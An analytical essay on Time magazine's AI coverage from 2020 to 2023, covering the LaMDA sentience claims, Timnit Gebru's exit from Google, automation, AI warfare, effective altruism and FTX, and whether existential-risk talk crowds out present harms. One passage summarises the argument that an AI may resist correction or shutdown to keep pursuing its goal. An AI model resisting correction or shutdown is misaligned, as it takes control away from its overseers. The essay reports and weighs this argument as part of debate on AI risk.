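Google said that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient, and "lots of evidence against it". Michigan Public (2022) reported that Google also said hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to the program and no one else had made such a claim. This second argument is weak, because the number of people who think a program is sentient doesn't determine whether it is, and Google had an obvious interest in the result. In July, Google fired Lemoine for breaking its employment and data security policies, and called his claims "wholly unfounded".

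Google was very likely right that the transcripts were poor evidence, but Lemoine's position was more careful than the jokes about it suggested. In their document, he and his colleague claimed only that LaMDA's argument "at least deserves to be examined", and there was, and still is, no agreed test that could have replaced his conversations. Lodewick reported that Lemoine also denied hiring a lawyer for LaMDA, a detail that had made him look foolish. He said he had introduced a lawyer after the program asked for one, and that LaMDA had then retained the lawyer itself. He also raised other problems with LaMDA, calling it racist and biased, as Prater (2022) reported in *Google's AI chatbot*.

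His argument was weakest in its definition of "sentience". The Economist's *Could artificial intelligence become sentient?* noted that it was not clear what he meant by the word. He seems to have switched between self-awareness, personhood and the capacity to feel, which are different things.

Other publications took very different tones. In Fortune's *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, Kahn (2022) began with researchers' near-unanimous view that Lemoine was wrong, but argued that the affair exposed big problems in the field. Guterl (2022) met Lemoine for Newsweek's *How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend, the Machine* and thought he did not seem disconnected from reality.

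### What Time printed about sentience

Time had taken a position on AI sentience five months before Lemoine went public. Its profile of Gebru said that she and her co-authors "knew that despite appearances, these AIs were nowhere near sentient", and moved directly to the comparison with parrots. By writing "knew" in its own voice, Time treated the question as settled. The parrot argument is about meaning, so it can't settle whether the models are sentient. Most people would agree that a real parrot can feel pain even though it doesn't understand the sentences it repeats.

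Time returned to the subject after ChatGPT came out, when Perrigo interviewed the chatbot on December 2, 2022. He mentioned Lemoine and LaMDA only briefly and named neither. He emphasized deception, saying that a program that could convince people it was human might spread falsehoods, give bad advice, or lead lonely users to believe that it loved them. Perrigo wrote, without attributing the view to anyone, that even the best AI systems "cannot think in any way comparable to a human brain".

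The warning about deception was sound whether or not the programs had feelings. Perrigo's use of ChatGPT's replies was less sound. He wrote that the illusion of a mind broke down when he asked about it, because ChatGPT described itself as incapable of understanding and denied being sentient. But he added that this was "no fluke", since OpenAI had retrained its model after criticism of GPT-3, which would often write as if it were a real person. If training explains the denial, it is not evidence about sentience, and neither was LaMDA's claim to be a person. To his credit, Perrigo did warn readers not to take the replies as accurate or as evidence about a mind.

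He also quoted people who were less sure which words to use. Kanjun Qiu, who ran the AI company Generally Intelligent, asked whether producing a good next character could count as understanding. Her colleague Josh Albrecht thought that words like "understand", which people developed for one another, might not fit these models, and that "we need new words".

### The question in 2026

Toohey (2026), in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, summarizes a vivid recent argument against AI consciousness by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. If someone has a language model write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, nobody thinks that two conscious beings have appeared. If the characters are instead a helpful chatbot and a user, and a person types the user's lines, the model is still doing the same thing. Chiang therefore concludes that the chatbot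 is as fictional as the Caesar character.

This is a strong objection to Lemoine's evidence, because a character's statements about its feelings are not testimony from the system that produces the character. It is a weaker objection to the possibility of sentience. Even if the chatbot is a character, the system that writes it might have experiences, just as a novelist has feelings though the novel's characters do not.

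Google and Anthropic now openly study whether AI could be conscious, according to *Blake Lemoine Warned Humanity That AI Could Be Conscious* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on the Washington Post. In the article, Cambridge professor Lucius Caviola recalls that everyone thought Lemoine was crazy, and says that several people at Google now work directly on the problem. A directory he helped compile lists at least 46 organizations in the field. Researchers' willingness to investigate the question has changed more than their beliefs. Neuroscientists generally still doubt that current models are conscious or soon will be, and Caviola expects public opinion to depend more on people's experiences with chatbots than on scientific evidence.

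Google's AI laboratory DeepMind hired its first in-house philosopher, Henry Shevlin, in 2026. Shevlin argues that we may never be able to tell whether an AI has become conscious. Three months before he was hired, an AI agent emailed him about this argument and wrote that it did not know whether there was "something it's like to be me", according to *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious* (Faisal, 2026). This statement is more cautious than LaMDA's and probably more persuasive, but a model that has learned from decades of philosophy could write it whether or not it was conscious.

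## Present harms and risks to humanity's future

Time described two kinds of damage that AI can do. Present harms are those that AI systems, or the work of making them, already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance, or badly paid work like that of the moderators in Nairobi. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Time investigated present harms at length and mostly mentioned existential risk in passing.

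### Gebru and the question of power

In January 2022 Time published Perrigo's profile of Timnit Gebru, who had lost her job as co-lead of Google's ethical AI team 13 months earlier. Google had asked her to retract the paper that compared language models to parrots, or to remove her name and those of her Google colleagues. Gebru replied that she would remove the names only if Google explained its objections and identified the people behind them. Otherwise, she would leave after finishing some outstanding work with her team. She also emailed a group of women in Google's AI division, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices".

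On December 2, 2020, Google rejected Gebru's conditions and accepted her resignation with immediate effect, citing her email to colleagues as conduct unfit for a manager. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She had offered to resign at a later date, and only if Google refused her terms. Because Google chose the date and gave her behavior as the reason, her departure looks more like a dismissal.

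Her best-known earlier work was *Gender Shades*, a study of facial recognition that she wrote with Joy Buolamwini of MIT. Perrigo reported that systems from IBM and Microsoft detected white faces almost perfectly but did much worse on darker-skinned people, particularly Black women. (The study actually tested whether the systems could tell men from women in photographs.) The training images included many white men and very few Black women, and both companies updated their data after the study.

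Better data can reduce that kind of error, but Gebru's larger argument was about power. She wanted people to ask who builds AI, who benefits from it and who decides its future. A facial-recognition system that works equally well on everyone is still a surveillance tool, and arguably a more effective one. She told European lawmakers that the best safeguard would be "curbing the power of the companies who develop it", and she wanted more legal protection for technology workers who object to what their employers are making.

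Perrigo quoted an unpublished note that Gebru wrote after a 2015 conference where she was one of only a few Black attendees. She wrote that she was very concerned about AI's future because of the "homogeneous, one-dimensional group of men" developing it, "not because of the risk of rogue machines taking over".

A year to the day after leaving Google, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR, with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and other donors. One of its first projects was to use AI to study the legacies of apartheid in satellite images of South African townships. DAIR was also working on a standard under which researchers would document how they collected a data set and what its limits were. Perrigo stressed that DAIR had few ties to Silicon Valley money.

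The profile has better evidence for bias than for the argument about power. As evidence of bias, Perrigo cited *Gender Shades* and a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which found that software used in American courts was more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high-risk. For the argument about power, he relied on Gebru's departure and on people who agreed with her, such as Meredith Whittaker, another former Google researcher. He wrote that the large technology companies could not disagree more, but he quoted nobody making their case.

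### Jobs lost to machines

Job loss is another present harm, and Semuels had reported on it in August 2020. She began with Larry Collins, 63, who had collected tolls on a bridge near San Francisco for 23 years. When the pandemic came, California closed the booths and switched to windshield tags and mailed bills. This automation, which hardly counts as AI, replaced Collins and about 185 other toll collectors.

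Semuels's evidence about call centers was more relevant. The head of LivePerson, which sells chatbots, told her that 100 people and its software could do the work of 1,000 agents. When she tried a LivePerson chatbot at a wedding-dress chain, it promised to connect her to a stylist, but she never heard back.

Some of the article's numbers were weak. The prediction that AI would take a billion jobs in ten years came from the chief executive of Udacity, which sells retraining courses. The article also cited an estimate that 42% of the jobs lost in the pandemic were gone forever, but this included jobs lost for any reason. American payrolls were back at their pre-pandemic level by the summer of 2022, though that does not mean people like Collins found new work.

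Semuels was more convincing about why employers automate and who loses out. The economist Daron Acemoglu told her that an American business pays about $30 in taxes when it spends $100 on a worker, and about $3 when it spends the same on equipment. The United States was spending 0.1% of its national output on helping workers change jobs, less than half of what it spent 30 years before. Like Gebru, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, contrasted his concern with an apocalypse when he told Semuels that the real problem "isn't so much a robot apocalypse" as people who cannot get retraining.

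### Kissinger and Schmidt on war

Time also interviewed two people who did worry about catastrophe, the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the former Google chairman Eric Schmidt. In *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, which Fortune (2023) dates to 2021, they discussed *The Age of AI*, their book with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. The article's full headline described a campaign to stop dangerous AI, but Kissinger said he opposed eliminating the technology and that it needed a philosophy to guide it.

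Kissinger's main example was a war between the United States and China. An AI weapon ordered to hit one target might select another that better fit its objective, and nobody had tested how AI fighter planes on opposing sides would interact. Each side would also be tempted to automate its response, because an attack might come faster than a person could analyze it. He compared this to the mobilization plans of 1914, which were so finely timed that governments could not stop them once they had started. Schmidt wanted countries to agree to limit how fast such systems run, and said the major powers were not discussing it.

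This was the clearest explanation in these articles of how AI might contribute to a catastrophe, and it does not require machines that are smarter than people. It also undermines Schmidt's response to a 2016 question about AI causing human extinction. He wondered then whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*), but in the war he described to Time, they might not have time to notice.

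### The effective altruism cover

Bajekal's cover story profiled the philosopher William MacAskill, who had just written a book defending longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Much of the article was instead about how much a comfortable person should give away, how to avoid crippling guilt, and MacAskill's decision to live on £26,000 a year.

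Bajekal mentions AI only in lists. It appears with climate change, man-made pathogens and nuclear weapons among the risks MacAskill had analyzed, and with South Asian air quality and farm-animal welfare among the causes of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. It is also among the problems that MacAskill said receive far less money than foreign aid. Bajekal never explains how AI could cause a catastrophe, though the words "advanced artificial intelligence" link to an explainer on the news site Vox.

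Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual reasoning. It is hard to specify exactly what we want from a machine, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. Whatever goal an AI has, it can pursue that goal better if it keeps running and acquires resources, so it may resist people who try to correct it or switch it off. If it is far more capable than they are, it may succeed. People could also misuse AI, for example to design a biological weapon. Time gave its readers the conclusion of the argument about resistance without the reasoning behind it. Each step of that reasoning can be disputed, and the conclusion depends on AI far beyond anything available in 2022.

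The cover story was much more specific about money. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave away more than $440 million in 2021, of which 28%, or about $123 million, went to longtermist work. That is around 33 times DAIR's $3.7 million, but it also covered biosecurity and building up the effective altruism movement. Bajekal gave no separate figure for AI. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed another $130 million in its first four months, mostly to longtermist causes.

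Bajekal was openly sympathetic to effective altruism and disclosed that she gave about 15% of her pretax income to charity, mostly to organizations that effective altruists recommend. Her donations went to global health, climate and animal welfare, so they are not evidence that she was committed to the movement's views on AI. She also quoted the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's charge, from a review titled *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, that effective altruism is little more than common decency. She did not quote anything in the review about robots.

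### Bankman-Fried and the collapse of FTX

Gebru and Bankman-Fried both appeared on Time's 2022 list of the 100 most influential people. Safiya Noble (2022), an academic who studies racism in search engines, called Gebru a "truth teller" in *Timnit Gebru* and wrote that Google had fired her, without mentioning Google's version. Time often invites outsiders to write these tributes, but one of its own correspondents wrote Bankman-Fried's. Chow, in *Sam Bankman-Fried*, wrote that Bankman-Fried often slept on a beanbag in his office, had pledged 99% of his earnings to philanthropy, and offered "a kinder and more impactful vision" in an industry full of scams.

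Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and more than $8 billion of its customers' money disappeared. Bajekal had put the combined fortunes of Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried at over $26 billion, most of which they had promised to give away. Nearly half of that total was now gone. Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund's leaders had resigned and said they didn't expect the fund to be able to honor many of its grants.

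The collapse also undermined the cover story's portrayal of the movement's character. MacAskill had told Bajekal that effective altruism needed culture-setters who were serious about their moral obligations. In March 2023, Time's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that at least three people had warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019 about Bankman-Fried, whom former colleagues considered dishonest and negligent. In 2022 MacAskill nevertheless vouched for him to Elon Musk, and the Future Fund gave about $33 million to organizations connected to MacAskill.

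MacAskill declined to answer detailed questions because an independent investigation was under way. Nobody accused the movement's leaders of a crime, and the people who had warned them said they had not foreseen fraud on this scale. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. He lost his appeal in June 2026 (McGreevy, 2026, *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid*) and had applied for a presidential pardon that same week (ABC News, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*).

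A donor's fraud does not make an argument about AI false. But Bajekal had described the people and the money without explaining the argument, so readers who relied on her article had little else to judge the idea by.

### How soon advanced AI would come

The case for working on existential risk in 2022 was stronger if advanced AI was likely to arrive soon. Schmidt told Time in 2021 that the technology would be "enormously powerful" within a decade. Bajekal reported no forecast from MacAskill, though he believed that choices made in our lifetimes could determine humanity's future.

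Schmidt has been right so far about speed. Within five years, language models were settling mathematical problems that had been open for decades. GPT-3's blunders proved a poor guide to later systems, though in 2022 they were a reasonable basis for doubting that anything like it could threaten humanity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, quotes a respondent who said the biggest misconception is that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

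Faster progress does not show that AI systems will escape human control. It also does not refute Gebru, because her argument did not depend on AI being weak. If anything, companies that control more capable systems have more of the power she objected to.

Experts have not converged on one danger either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them which three of 24 risks concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8%, the centralization of power by 23.5%, and dangerous capabilities by 21.6%. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. Gebru's and Kissinger's concerns ranked next to each other near the top.

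### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Critics of the focus on existential risk, including Gebru, often say it distracts from present harms. Bajekal reported a similar worry within effective altruism, where some members feared that existential threats would take priority over the urgent suffering that had brought them into the movement. MacAskill answered that so little money went to addressing these threats that redirecting a small amount to them could have an outsize effect.

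In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how headlines about AI affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All the groups then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

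The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The second experiment gave some evidence of distraction, as participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The third and largest experiment found no such effect.

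These are good experiments on a narrow question. People can worry about two things at once, but money a foundation spends on one is not available for the other, and reading five headlines is different from seeing years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point in its review of the research, saying that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention are still an open question.

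Swoboda and colleagues looked at institutions and found the distraction argument "largely unsupported". California's governor, for example, signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also thought that ChatGPT explained the boom in AI investment better than talk of extinction did. They conceded that some trade-offs were possible, since removing racist text from a data set might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. A bigger problem is that we can't tell from the continued attention to present harms how much attention they would otherwise have received.

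By contrast, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes talk of existential risk as an ideological distraction from surveillance and concentrated power, and argues that such talk diverts money and policy attention.

Time's own figures for 2021 give little support to the claim that longtermist work took money from research on present harms such as biased software. DAIR was funded by the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations, whereas Open Philanthropy's other large causes were global health and animal welfare, so if longtermist work took money from anything, it was probably from those causes. Existential risk did not crowd present harms out of the magazine either. Time was fairly typical in this respect, because news media in general concentrate on tangible harms to society, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025).

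The two concerns can also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) observed that research on existential risk rarely considered existing AI systems, and suggested ways these systems could worsen other threats to humanity. On this view, the surveillance and concentrated power that worried Gebru could matter to longtermists too.

### Whom to trust with the technology

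The biggest disagreement was about who should decide. Gebru wanted "people who are harmed by technology" to imagine the future they want, and the law to restrain companies. Schmidt expected the work to begin in "relatively small, relatively elite groups" of scientists and policy people, which someone would then have to connect. Kissinger's model was the professors who met on Saturday afternoons to discuss nuclear weapons and came up with arms control. MacAskill's movement relied on committed individuals and the billionaires they could persuade.

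Small expert groups have the advantage of understanding this technology, which few people did in 2021, and a public process might have been too slow to agree on rules for automated weapons. But such groups tend to resemble the one Gebru had complained about in 2015. Bajekal noted that the typical effective altruist was a white man in his 20s with a university degree.

The events of these years mostly supported Gebru's suspicion. Google hired a researcher to find problems, then forced her out after she found some in a lucrative product. Effective altruism's leaders apparently discounted warnings about a man who was giving them millions. Two cases are limited evidence, but in both, people with a financial interest had to judge unwelcome information, and outsiders could not make them act on it.

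Kissinger had at first held much the same view. When he first visited Google, he told the company he considered it a threat to civilization, because he thought one firm controlling what information people received was "extremely dangerous". He later wrote a book with Schmidt, its former chairman. When the interviewer said Schmidt had helped to create the problem he was describing, Schmidt replied, "I did, I am guilty".

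### After ChatGPT

From 2023 Time gave existential risk far more prominence. That March it published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about superhuman AI for two decades. He expected that if anyone built such an AI with current methods, it would kill everyone on Earth. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing illegal data centers. A June cover carried the words "The End of Humanity" above a question about how real the risk was.

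The people giving the warnings had also changed. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, left Google in May 2023, partly to speak freely about AI's dangers. The same month, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After that, a news magazine could hardly have confined the subject to its philosophy coverage.

Time also continued to cover AI's present harms and the companies developing it. It published Perrigo's report on OpenAI's Kenyan data labelers in January 2023, and a month later he and Chow wrote a cover story on technology companies' race to release AI products. In December 2025 the magazine named "the architects of AI", most of them chief executives, as its Person of the Year, a title it gives for influence, whether good or bad.
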